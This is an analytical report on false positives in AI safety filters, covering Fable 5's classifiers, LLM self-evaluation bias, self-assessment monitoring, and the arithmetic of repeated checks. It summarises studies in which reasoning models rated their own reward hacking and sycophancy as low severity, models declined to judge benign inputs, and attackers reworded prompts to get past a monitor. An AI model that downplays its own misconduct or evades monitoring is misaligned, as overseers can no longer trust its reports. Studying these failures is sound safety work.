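| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" |
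| Benign use | Debugging, patching known flaws, studying for a certificate | Allow |

One answer is that any block on harmless work is an error, because the filter treated a safe request as a possible attack. Anthropic expected and accepted such errors, but that doesn't make each block correct. The company often describes these blocks as errors too. It wrote that blocking almost all biology would produce many false positives, and that blocks on work in the benign group are "likely to be false positives as part of the safety margin".

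The other answer is that the filter worked as intended. Anthropic announced at launch that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus. Under that rule, sending a schoolchild's question about cells to Opus is not a mistake. The system card for Fable 5.1 fits this reading better, since it defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block".

Under Anthropic's stated policy, blocking debugging is a misfire, because Anthropic lists debugging as allowed. A biology question blocked in June was harmless but fell under an announced restriction, so blocking it was not a misfire under that policy. It is unclear whether blocking low-risk dual-use requests is a misfire, because Anthropic says it blocks a large share of them but would like to allow many.

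A more accurate classifier would stop blocking debugging, but it would keep blocking school biology until Anthropic changed the rule. A figure such as "60% fewer interventions" combines the effects of better classification and rule changes, so it can't show how much the classifier itself improved.

### Tests and complaints from outside

The day after the launch, the journalist Timothy B. Lee asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus. The same question got a normal answer a day later, as Lee reported in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The filter could evidently react to very basic biology, but we can't tell from one question asked on two days how often this happened. It is also unclear whether Anthropic adjusted the filter overnight or the classifier was inconsistent.

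Silicon Canals, a technology news site, complained that Fable 5 could not explain what a prion is without downgrading. It also quoted Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, calling the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". According to ilSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, security specialists were among those reporting false positives within hours of the release, but the article gives no example from their work. The one scientist it names, the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, said that standard cancer terminology had set off the filter. These complaints can't establish a false-positive rate, because people who hit a filter are far more likely to post about it than people who don't.

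In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an anonymous tester tried to measure the filter's false-positive rate by giving Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in the exam collection MMLU. The filter blocked 43 of the 120 questions (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

That total includes 30 questions from two subjects that the tester chose because the filter was expected to flag them. The filter blocked 11 of the 15 virology questions and none of the 15 computer security questions. Without these subjects, it blocked 32 of 90 questions, which is still 36%, so they didn't inflate the overall rate.

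The choice of the remaining subjects matters much more. Fable 5 answered all 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. In high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine, the filter blocked 32 of 45 questions, or 71%. A test of only the first three subjects would have found no blocks. The blocked questions included one about natural selection among giraffes and one about when muscles recover after exercise.

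The filter blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, and the tester concluded that it treated school biology more harshly than virology. The difference is only four questions, which could be chance. The test also took place before Anthropic rewrote the biology rules. Since Anthropic later said that it had blocked almost all biology on purpose, the result mostly confirms that the filter worked as planned. The filter blocked none of the computer security questions, which also fits Anthropic's plan to treat security education as benign.

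Filters on the newer Fable 5.1 still block some harmless material, such as Eisner's logic puzzles.

### What the user asked and what Claude found

The exam questions alone almost certainly triggered the blocks, because the tester had told the model to reply with a single letter, and a bare "C" can't help anyone make a weapon. Lee's question was probably also blocked for its own wording, since an ordinary definition of protein contains little that a classifier would flag.

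*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. Anthropic says that the classifiers can also act when the model produces potentially harmful output, and the first check on Fable 5.1 reads the model's internal activations. A session can therefore begin with an innocent request and later trigger the filter because of what Claude discovers while working.

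The blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (techtipsy, November 2026) gives a developer's first-person account of a similar case. The developer had asked Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in a product they were working on. Claude found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, and the developer agreed to it, but the safeguards then stopped the work. The developer eventually used GLM 5.3, an open-weights model, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the repair.

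Fixing a simple or known flaw is on Anthropic's benign list, so if the session contained nothing else, the block was a false positive. But the post doesn't name the Claude model or include a log. The trigger could have been the instruction to make the fix, Claude's description of the flaw or the new code. Claude might also have started attacking the flaw to prove it was real, which would have been closer to writing an exploit. The developer also complained that Claude wouldn't help check whether public attack code could be adapted to attack their services. Anthropic restricts that kind of work, so those refusals were probably intended.

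Anthropic's benchmark notes suggest that the filters interrupt ordinary work too. On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, and OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, Fable 5 scored zero on any task where the safeguards intervened. The notes don't specify how many tasks were affected or whether the assignment or the model's actions set off the filter.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that Claude Code recorded a switch to Opus in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so an evaluator who read only the answers could miss the intervention and credit Fable 5 with Opus's work. The anonymous tester also used Claude Code but got error messages with no answer, possibly because the tester ran each question from a script.

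### Earlier release against lost work

Anthropic estimates that narrowing the biology classifier before release would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the large majority who never ask about viruses or exploits. It argues that an answer from Opus is much better than a refusal. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the safeguards overeager, but pointed out in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that nobody had to use Fable and that Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms as before. An app user who hits the filter is therefore no worse off than if Anthropic had held the model back.

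Critics reply that the filters withhold the model where it could be most useful, and Anthropic's own evidence supports them. In blind comparisons, its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time, so a biologist sent to Opus gets substantially weaker help. Even after the August revision, Anthropic said that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

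Anthropic lets vetted professionals bypass some of the filters. The developer whose session was stopped objected to the terms for this access, which they said required an identity document, a wait of several business days and giving up any exemption from data retention. Those requirements are burdensome for someone who needs to make a one-line fix.

The filters are also unpredictable. A question can fail one day and succeed the next, and the July classifier made routine debugging less reliable three weeks after launch. This is a nuisance for chat users but a bigger problem for companies whose products depend on the API. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

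Anthropic compares the filters with not releasing the model at all, while its critics compare them with a narrower filter on the same model. Anthropic had built a narrower biology filter by August, but outsiders can't tell whether it could have been ready in June. The delay seems easiest to defend in biology, where Anthropic believed the model could give a weapons developer help that was unavailable elsewhere.

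The July coding classifier is harder to defend on safety grounds. Every model that Anthropic tested could write the exploit demonstration in the Amazon report, so blocking it in Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, while the classifier disrupted routine debugging. Anthropic developed the classifier while working with the government to get the export controls lifted, and may have had to add it to bring Fable 5 back.

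The developer who switched to GLM argued that criminals simply use models without safeguards. This is a good objection to blocking searches for flaws that those models can already find, but a weaker one when the vulnerabilities are much harder and, according to Anthropic, only a model like Fable 5 or a top expert could discover them. Judging whether the wider margin was worth its false positives would require knowing how many serious attacks it stopped that a narrower one would have missed, and Anthropic's announcements do not include that number.

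## Does a model judge its own text too harshly or too leniently?

Self-evaluation is a cheaper alternative to separate classifiers like those on Fable 5. Suppose a model has just explained the chemistry of ammonium nitrate and rereads its answer to decide whether the rules allow it. There are reasons to expect the model to judge the answer too harshly or too leniently.

A model might judge its own text too leniently. If it has no information that a compound is dangerous, it will miss the danger both when writing the answer and when checking it. It may also rate its own text more favourably because the phrasing and reasoning match what it would produce. If so, false positives should be rare, since a model with a strong tendency to reject fertiliser chemistry would probably have declined to write the answer.

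A model might instead judge its own text too harshly. When told to look for faults, a model trained to follow instructions may invent one, because the instruction implies that there are some. It could then reject the fertiliser answer for mentioning explosives, even though it had just written that answer without objection.

The same model could be too harsh on some of its own text and too lenient on the rest. Most of the evidence for leniency comes from studies in which a judge compares two or more answers by quality. A safety check accepts or rejects a single text, so a model could rank its own answer above all the others and still reject it for breaking the rules.

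### Favouring its own answers

The best-known study of this bias, called self-preference, is *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024). According to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), the study found that leading models could recognise their own text and favoured it, and that the bias was stronger where recognition was stronger. Fine-tuning increased both recognition and bias.

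A model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Early studies counted how often a model chose its own text without establishing which text was better. According to *Breaking the Mirror*, later researchers separated deserved preference from bias by using human preferences, questions with verifiable answers, or reference labels from uninvolved models.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) identified a problem that remains even with reference labels, which is that a judge can look biased toward its own answer when the question is just hard for it. Suppose a judge compares its own wrong answer with a correct one and picks its own 40% of the time. Since the judge got the question wrong, the question is probably hard for it, and it may be close to guessing. The remedy is to replace its answer with another model's wrong answer. If the judge now picks the wrong answer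 36% of the time, only the remaining 4 points can be self-preference.

Those percentages are invented, but the real correction was about as large. On average, the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in reproductions of four landmark papers. Half of the reported self-preference values lost statistical significance, and 44% of the experiments should have shown no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers. Some self-preference remained after the correction, but much less than the earlier papers had suggested.

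Newer work on medical answers also finds this bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with the ranks the same answer received from outside judges. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, including models whose answers rarely came first. The effect remained after corrections for presentation order and for judges that score everything generously, and removing the scoring guide did not weaken it. The paper concludes, partly from earlier research, that rewriting the guide is not an effective way to control the bias. If the same holds for safety checks, a more precise written policy may not make a model stricter with itself.

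This method measures disagreement with other judges, who could be wrong. A model's text presumably reflects its own standard of good medicine, so the model will tend to approve of that text on a second reading even if it doesn't favor its own writing. Hiding names would not remove this shared blind spot.

In this study, telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found almost the reverse. Its judges scored selections instead of generated prose, so there was no writing style to recognise. With authorship hidden, self-preference disappeared, and judges scored their own selections slightly lower than others' after the researchers controlled for selection quality and judge severity. Labelling a selection "self" raised its score and labelling it "other" lowered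 it, regardless of who had made it.

The two results are compatible if a model can favour text for more than one reason. A medical answer carries its author's style and beliefs whether or not it is labelled. A bare selection carries much less of both, so the label can have a larger effect. This does not explain why naming the author slightly reduced the bias in the medical study. One guess is that a judge tries to compensate when it sees its own name among the candidates.

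In a safety check, self-preference would make the model more lenient toward its own borderline text, which would lower both the false-positive rate and recall. The size of the effect is hard to estimate, because moving an answer up one place in a ranking doesn't necessarily change a yes-or-no verdict.

### Playing down misconduct

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives them more of their own work to assess. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined how such models describe their own misbehaviour after a hint in the task has influenced them. The types of misbehaviour included reward hacking, in which a model games the way its work is scored, and sycophancy, in which it defers to the user's opinion. A separate model rated each case on the same scale:

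- Low severity meant that the misbehaviour showed up in the model's thoughts or actions but left its output unaffected.
- Medium severity meant that it had partly influenced those thoughts or actions and might have left traces in the output.
- High severity meant that it had shaped the thoughts, the actions and the output.

The separate judge rated 478 of the self-reported cases as medium or high severity. The models had rated 474 of these as low, and only one self-report matched the judge's rating. No model rated its own conduct as high severity.

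This looks like strong evidence of leniency, and it comes from a task closer to a safety check than picking the better of two essays. But the judge had already found something fairly serious in all 478 cases, so they could hardly show a model being too hard on itself. The models also rated nearly everything as low, whatever the judge's rating, so they may have barely used the scale. Their confusion extended to the type of misbehaviour. In one version of the experiment, gpt-oss-120b labelled most of its reward hacking as sycophancy.

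### Rejecting correct answers

The classic evidence that models can be too harsh comes from *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), in which GPT-4 checked its own solutions to arithmetic puzzles, graph-colouring problems and planning tasks. A program can verify every solution to such problems, which makes wrong rejections easy to identify. GPT-4 rejected some of its own correct solutions.

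GPT-4's errors could come from a tendency to invent faults or from an inability to do the task. In graph colouring, no two connected points may share a colour, and a model that loses track of the connections will report clashes that don't exist and miss real ones. Better reasoning should reduce both errors, but a tendency to invent faults might persist. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and current reasoning models can do much harder mathematics, so its error rates are a poor guide to theirs.

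There is no such program for checking answers against safety rules. A model can claim that almost any chemistry answer "could assist" a bomb-maker, and the claim is vague enough to be hard to refute. This seems to make faults easier to invent than in a colouring puzzle, but the puzzle results can't show whether models invent more of them.

### Claude's assessments of its own conversations

According to Business Today, Anthropic's self-evaluation system has operated since June 2026, covers a large part of Claude's traffic worldwide and is available on every Claude model released since Fable 5. As Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, the system appends a short instruction after each response for Claude to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then records whether there was a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it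 involved, how urgently a person should review the conversation and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

The user doesn't see any of this. The check takes little extra computing because Claude has just processed the whole conversation and the results are still in memory. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), puts the increase at under 2%, compared with nearly a quarter for some separate safety models.

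On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger, more expensive classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The reported false-positive rate was 1%.

That 1% false-positive rate doesn't measure how harsh Claude is. 凤凰网 describes a comparison of four models of different sizes, in which recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest while the false-positive rate stayed at 1%. Four such different models are unlikely to have the same rate by accident, so the researchers must have fixed it and then measured recall. They could have adjusted a model to 1% whether its raw verdicts were far too suspicious or far too trusting.

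The reference labels come from another AI system and can be wrong. If that stronger classifier wrongly flags a harmless toxicology question and Claude does too, the agreement counts in Claude's favour. Training may make such agreement more likely. 凤凰网 reports that Claude learned to write its assessments from examples by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and was then rewarded partly for matching that model's priority scores. Claude is therefore also likely to miss what that model misses.

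The main label concerns the user's request, so if someone asks for ransomware and Claude refuses, Claude should flag the conversation even though its reply was harmless. The 22% that Claude missed therefore can't be read as leniency towards its own text. To isolate any such leniency, Anthropic would need to have a second model of similar ability assess the same conversations, then compare only the verdicts on the replies.

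Self-assessment flags conversations for review but doesn't block them, so its mistakes are much less disruptive. Claude Sonnet 4.5's weapons classifiers flagged 0.05% of traffic, so a filter that wrongly blocked 1% of harmless conversations would be at least twenty times as disruptive, although self-assessment covers many more kinds of harm. 凤凰网 reports that self-assessment would also work poorly as a real-time barrier. It would cut attackers' success only from 79% to 54%, because they could see which wording was blocked and try another.

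The system groups each day's flags by organisation and passes accounts with repeated high-priority flags to Anthropic's safety staff. A single mistaken flag on a biology student will usually not reach them. It may still reduce the student's privacy, since Business Today notes that Anthropic may retain flagged conversations for investigation. People who do authorised security testing would presumably be flagged every day, but an administrator can add a note to the instruction listing the permitted targets. Claude then doesn't flag work on those targets but still flags attacks on others.

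### Safety judges against human labels

Human labels give a firmer measure of false positives than another model's opinion does. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, June 2026) compares four checkers with the majority view of three human annotators on 596 responses. One checker was a classifier trained for the purpose, and the other three were small open models that Gao prompted to act as judges. Each had to decide whether a response gave the harmful help requested. The counts below are calculated from the precision (the share of flags that are correct), recall and accuracy that Gao reports.

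| Checker | Harmful responses missed (of 270) | Benign responses flagged (of 326) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 7 (3%) | 52 (16%) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 95 (35%) | 41 (13%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 223 (83%) | 3 (1%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 254 (94%) | 2 (1%) |

Gao's prompt described each of the three models as a "strict" safety classifier, but only Phi had a high false-positive rate. The two Qwen models let nearly everything through, including harmful responses. This suggests that such an instruction doesn't reliably make models flag faults that aren't there.

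This is only weak evidence against the harshness hypothesis. The models were small and compressed, and Gao concedes that the untuned prompt may explain part of the low recall. Every response in the set was to a harmful request, so the "benign" ones were cases where a model had refused or failed to provide what was asked. A judge might treat an ordinary explanation of fertiliser differently. The judges were also grading other models' text, so the result concerns model judges in general and is not direct evidence about self-preference.

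### Judges that decline to judge

A checker can also fail by giving no verdict. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) asked three Claude models to screen 844 protein sequences, made up of 482 safe stand-ins for toxins and 362 benign sequences. Two of the models often declined to engage with a sequence, so the false-positive rate depends on how one counts those cases.

| Model | Toxin stand-ins declined | Benign sequences declined | False positives, ignoring declined items | False positives, counting them as rejections |
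|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% | 0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.3% | 6.6% | 1.5% | 8.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Sonnet either judges harmless sequences perfectly or obstructs more than a third of them, depending on how a laboratory's software handles sequences Sonnet declines to judge. If the software needs explicit approval to continue, a declined sequence is effectively rejected, and the last column applies. If the software treats the lack of an answer as approval, the harmless sequences get through, but so do most of the toxins.

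Haiku's record looks the best apart from its recall, which was zero because it approved all 482 toxin stand-ins. Its explanations described features of each sequence, so it wasn't repeating a stock reply. It often mistook toxins for defensins or antimicrobial peptides, which are proteins that organisms use against infection, and many of the stand-ins do share a defensin's folded shape. It rejected only one benign sequence, because it wrongly thought two letter codes were invalid.

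Opus was 11.5 times as likely to decline a toxin stand-in as a benign sequence, and Sonnet was 2.2 times as likely, so a refusal was informative, at least from Opus. Ali and colleagues still regard declining as a response to policy, because it doesn't show that the model analysed the sequence. The refusals may also have come from the provider's usage filter rather than the model, since the filter had blocked the requests to Opus in an earlier measurement. The rates also depend on the sample. In a smaller run on 100 of the same benign sequences, Opus returned no verdict for 18.

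The same problem interferes with safety research. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) used Claude Opus 5 as the judge, with a prompt explaining that the text already existed and that refusing to label it would prevent no harm. Opus 5 still declined some items. The researchers passed those to Opus 4.8 and labelled the remainder by hand.

None of these models had written the material they declined. In self-evaluation, a model might write a harmless paragraph on snake venom and then decline to respond when asked to screen it for biological danger.

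### What a fair test needs

An ordinary self-check can't separate the effects of how alarming a text is, who wrote it and who the judging model thinks wrote it. A fair test would collect several models' answers to the same requests and have people label them against a written policy without knowing which model wrote each one. Every model would then judge every answer once with the author hidden, once with the true author shown and once with a false author shown.

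Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A rejects 6% of its own benign answers and 4% of model B's. A seems to be hard on itself. But a third model, C, rejects 7% of A's benign answers and 4% of B's, so A's answers evidently contain more that alarms a checker. If r(judge, author) is the share of an author's benign answers that a judge rejects, the bias is:

[r(A, A) − r(A, B)] − [r(C, A) − r(C, B)] = (6 − 4) − (7 − 4) = −1 percentage point

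A negative result means A is lenient towards its own text. Here A is slightly lenient, even though it rejects its own answers more often than B's. The comparison model should come from a different developer, because a close relative of A may judge text in similar ways. Measuring the effect of the label requires a separate comparison of verdicts on identical text marked "yours" and "another model's".

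The tester should also vary the instruction. "Does this answer comply with the policy?" and "List the ways in which this answer violates the policy" may get different verdicts on the same text, and only comparing them would directly test whether asking a model to look for faults leads it to report false ones. The test also needs to include harmful answers and count declined items separately.

Such a test needs roughly 2,300 benign texts per condition to reliably distinguish a false-positive rate of 1% from one of 2%, if each condition uses different texts. Gao had 326. Human labels would be most of the expense, but they are hard to do without. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic advises developers to validate AI graders against human experts, and to measure how often a model rejects harmless requests as well as how often it complies with harmful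 ones.

Chae and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of authorship, since they hid it in one experiment and applied labels regardless of the true source in another. But their task has no correct answers, so no answer can be wrongly rejected. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* has the best control for difficulty, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* compares hidden with revealed authors on the same answers, but both study judgements of quality rather than safety. Gao has human safety labels, but no model judged its own answers. Self-judgement would be straightforward to add by having each judge answer the same requests and annotators label the new answers. Gao ran all four checkers on a single free graphics processor, so with small models the judging would cost very little.

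## When repeated checking multiplies false rejections

Most of the error rates so far describe one verdict on one text, but real systems often check many times. A filter scores every reply in a long conversation, a monitor judges every command an agent runs, and a self-critique loop sends the same answer back to the model for round after round of criticism. The argument that this repetition makes false positives much worse has three premises and a conclusion:

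1. Checkers sometimes reject benign output.
2. Systems check output many times.
3. A benign item seldom recovers once a checker has rejected it.
4. Therefore the share of benign output that ends up rejected climbs above the share that a single check rejects.

Many deployed systems satisfy the first two premises, but those premises show only that false rejections accumulate, meaning that a session with more checks is more likely to contain at least one. The conclusion about amplification depends on the premise about recovery.

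### How misfires accumulate

Suppose a checker rejects each benign item with probability p, and each verdict is independent of the others. All n items pass with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one misfire is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Anthropic's two-stage cascade flagged 0.05% of exchanges. At that rate, a run of 100 benign exchanges has about a 4.9% chance of including at least one that is wrongly flagged. At 2.5%, close to PGuard's average rate on responses, the chance is about 64% for a run of 40.

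*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) gives the same formula for monitors that check an agent's work step by step, and points out that it is exact only if the false alarms are independent. Real false alarms probably cluster by topic, as Fable 5's blocks on biology did. In the extreme case, where a conversation's topic decides every verdict in it, 2.5% of conversations would contain 40 false alarms each and the rest none, so the chance of at least one would be 2.5% instead of 64%.

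The checker rejects 2.5% of the replies in both cases, so the rejection rate has not increased. But false rejections still accumulate over a long task, and they can ruin it if a single one is enough to end it.

Claude Code has an auto mode, in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions so that the user doesn't have to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier blocked 0.4% of benign actions in a test on employees' traffic. At that rate, if errors are independent, a session in which the classifier checks 26 benign actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false denial. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a denial, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", but false denials alone would produce that figure if each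 session had about that many benign checks.

### Rejection and recovery

Amplification requires one verdict to affect what happens next. In the simplest model, every benign item is either accepted or rejected, and each round can change its state. Let a be the chance that the next round rejects an accepted item, and b the recovery rate, the chance that it accepts a rejected one. If r_t is the rejected share after t rounds, then:

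r_(t+1) = (1 − r_t)a + r_t(1 − b)

The first term counts new rejections and the second counts old ones that persist. The share stops changing when new rejections balance recoveries, so that (1 − r)a = rb. Solving for r gives the long-run share:

r = a / (a + b)

The first check rejects a share *a* of fresh items, so repeated checking multiplies the rejected share by 1/(*a* + *b*). Repetition therefore increases rejections only when *a* + *b* is below 1.

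The table uses a = 5% throughout and starts with no items rejected.

| Recovery rate b | Rejected after 5 rounds | Rejected after 20 rounds | Long-run share | Factor over a single check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 0.95 |
| 95% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 1 |
| 60% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 1.5 |
| 5% | 20.5% | 43.9% | 50% | 10 |
| 0% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 100% | 20 |

With b = 95%, each round rejects 5% of all items regardless of earlier verdicts, as it would if verdicts were independent. The independence assumption that produces the 64% figure for accumulation therefore also rules out amplification. With b = 0, an item stays accepted only if it passes every round, so the rejected share after t rounds is 1 − (1 − a)^t. This is the accumulation formula applied to repeated checks of one item.

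Each round multiplies the gap between the current share and the long-run share by 1 − a − b. At b = 5% that factor is 0.9, so after five rounds the share has moved less than halfway to 50%.

An accurate checker can have a large amplification factor and still reject few benign items. If a is 0.05% and b is 5%, the long-run share of benign items rejected is about 1%, nearly twenty times the single-check rate. The share would reach half only if recovery were as rare as misfires.

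### Sending the same text back

Resubmitting rejected text unchanged often fails because checkers tend to repeat their verdicts. When *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) sent unchanged cases to safety judges again, general-purpose language models changed between 4.0% and 8.6% of their verdicts. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, changed none on the task for which the study reports its result. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 agent runs eight times each and reached the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of them.

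The changes in verdict seem concentrated in close calls. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare 50 pairs of answers ten times each, with temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. Forty pairs got the same verdict every time. On the other ten, about a third of repeat comparisons disagreed. At a higher temperature, judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) changed about 14% of verdicts on average, but one judge's flip rate on a single question was 56%.

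Those two studies tested judgements of quality, but safety checks may well behave similarly. If so, a benign answer that was only just rejected would have a fair chance of passing on a second attempt, while one that the checker confidently mistook for a bomb recipe would have almost none.

However, a perfectly consistent checker doesn't amplify anything either. It rejects the same 5% of texts in every round, so after the first round a and b are both zero and the share stays at 5%. The argument therefore also requires the premise that accepted texts can still be rejected later. Rewriting can create that risk because every draft gives the checker new text to misjudge. Random verdicts can create it too, if the system treats one rejection as final.

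A second check of a different kind can reverse most false rejections. Auto mode's first stage gives a quick yes-or-no verdict, is instructed to lean towards blocking, and wrongly flags 8.5% of benign actions. The second stage reads the same material with nearly the same prompt, but reasons before deciding. It clears about 95% of the false flags, leaving 0.4% of benign actions blocked. However, it also lets through more actions that should be blocked. On 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%.

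### Do two judges make the same mistakes?

How much a second checker helps depends on how far its errors overlap with the first's. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested two judges on 6,826 benign tool calls, the commands an agent uses to act. The judges were versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion and 2 billion parameters, and each had to decide whether the user's request warranted the call.

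Both judges flagged the same 113 calls. The smaller one alone flagged another 322, and the larger one alone flagged another 392. The last column shows what independent errors would have produced.

| Blocking rule | Benign calls blocked | Share | Share if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller judge flags | 435 | 6.4% | – |
| Larger judge flags | 505 | 7.4% | – |
| Either judge flags | 827 | 12.1% | 13.3% |
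| Both judges flag | 113 | 1.7% | 0.5% |

(The paper gives 1.82% for the rule that requires agreement, slightly more than its counts imply.)

Assuming that the two judges err independently gives a decent estimate of false rejections when a flag from either judge blocks a call. Adding the second judge nearly doubles the false rejections, and the overlap between the judges' errors lowers the rate by only about one percentage point. The same assumption badly underestimates false rejections when both judges must flag a call to block it, because shared errors are about three and a half times as common as they would be if the judges erred independently. Even so, requiring agreement blocks far fewer benign calls than either judge does alone.

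In the same counts, the larger judge accepted 74% of the calls that the smaller one had wrongly flagged, and the smaller judge accepted 78% of those that the larger one had wrongly flagged. If their errors were independent, both recovery rates would have been about 93%. Having a sibling model recheck a rejected call therefore usually works, but it fails more often than expected from the error rates alone.

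The judges tended to make different kinds of mistake. The larger one flagged legitimate work that needed special access, such as logging in to a software registry. The smaller one rejected harmless commands that only listed files, classing them as irrelevant to the request. The monitor's fast classifier wrongly marked 1,116 benign calls as critical. When these went to the smaller judge, only about 4.5% stayed blocked, less than that judge's usual 6.4%, which suggests that the classifier and the judge tended to err on different calls.

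Requiring both judges to agree before rejecting a call also lets through any harmful call that either one misses, and the smaller judge missed two. But all of the harmful calls contained the same command, so the test is weak evidence of how many varied attacks the rule would let through.

Other studies find overlapping errors in larger panels, though they count all errors, not just false rejections. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between two judges' errors, which left ten judges with about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39. All nine of its judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Rechecking those items with other judges on the panel would not have corrected the errors.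 *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are also more alike between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Using more accurate checkers may therefore reduce false rejections but make the remaining ones more likely to fall on the same texts.

Measuring overlap by testing each checker separately can still give misleading results, because checkers run in sequence may interfere with one another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) combined the separate results of seven safeguards and estimated a false-refusal rate of 60%, but the rate was 83% when all seven ran together. A likely reason is that some of the safeguards alter the prompt before the next one receives it.

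### Where repeated self-correction converges

The two-state model has the same algebra as an existing theory about models that correct their own answers. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, start from two probabilities. The confidence level, CL, is the chance that a model keeps a correct answer when it tries again. The critique score, CS, is the chance that it turns a wrong answer into a correct one. If both stay constant, accuracy after t rounds is:

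Acc_t = U − α^t(U − Acc_0), where U = CS / (1 − CL + CS) and α = CL − CS

Here U is the limit that accuracy approaches, and α controls how quickly it gets there. If a = 1 − CL and b = CS, the long-run share of wrong answers is a/(a + b), the same as the long-run share of rejections.

Yang and colleagues estimated the two probabilities from one round of correction and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. They tested some, but not all, pairings of eight models and eight datasets, and the predictions were close to the measured curves. In a separate experiment, they set the initial accuracy of Meta's Llama 3 8B at levels from 0% to 100%, and accuracy converged to the same value each time.

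If safety checking worked the same way, a better first check would not lower the long-run false-positive rate. A developer could halve the false rejections of first drafts, but if later rounds stayed the same, there would eventually be as many as before. The long-run rate would fall only if later rounds rejected fewer accepted answers or accepted more rejected ones.

The theory also predicts when another round does harm. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls the two probabilities the harm rate and the recovery rate, and notes that the balance between them depends on how many answers were right to begin with. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) calculates the break-even point. If 95% of answers are already right, the recovery rate has to be 19 times the harm rate to keep accuracy level. The same arithmetic applies when a checker accepts or rejects benign answers.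 If 95% currently pass and the next round would wrongly reject 2% of those, it has to accept at least 38% of the previously rejected ones to keep the acceptance rate from falling.

The experiments support the algebra but don't give values of a and b for safety filters, because they measured whether answers matched a key, and a correct answer can still trigger a filter. The models were also small or are now old. It would take separate evidence to show whether a safety critique behaves this way when a model rewrites its own answer.

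### When the rates are not constant

Both models assume that an item's future depends only on its current state. Yang and colleagues met this assumption by giving the model only its latest answer. Many real loops keep earlier drafts and criticisms in the context, so two accepted answers with different histories may face different risks of rejection. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b became less accurate over successive rounds of refinement because flawed drafts in its context made later drafts more likely to repeat the same errors. In a safety loop, an earlier accusation of harm might similarly make further rejections more likely, whereas a rewrite that removes the offending word could make recovery much more likely.

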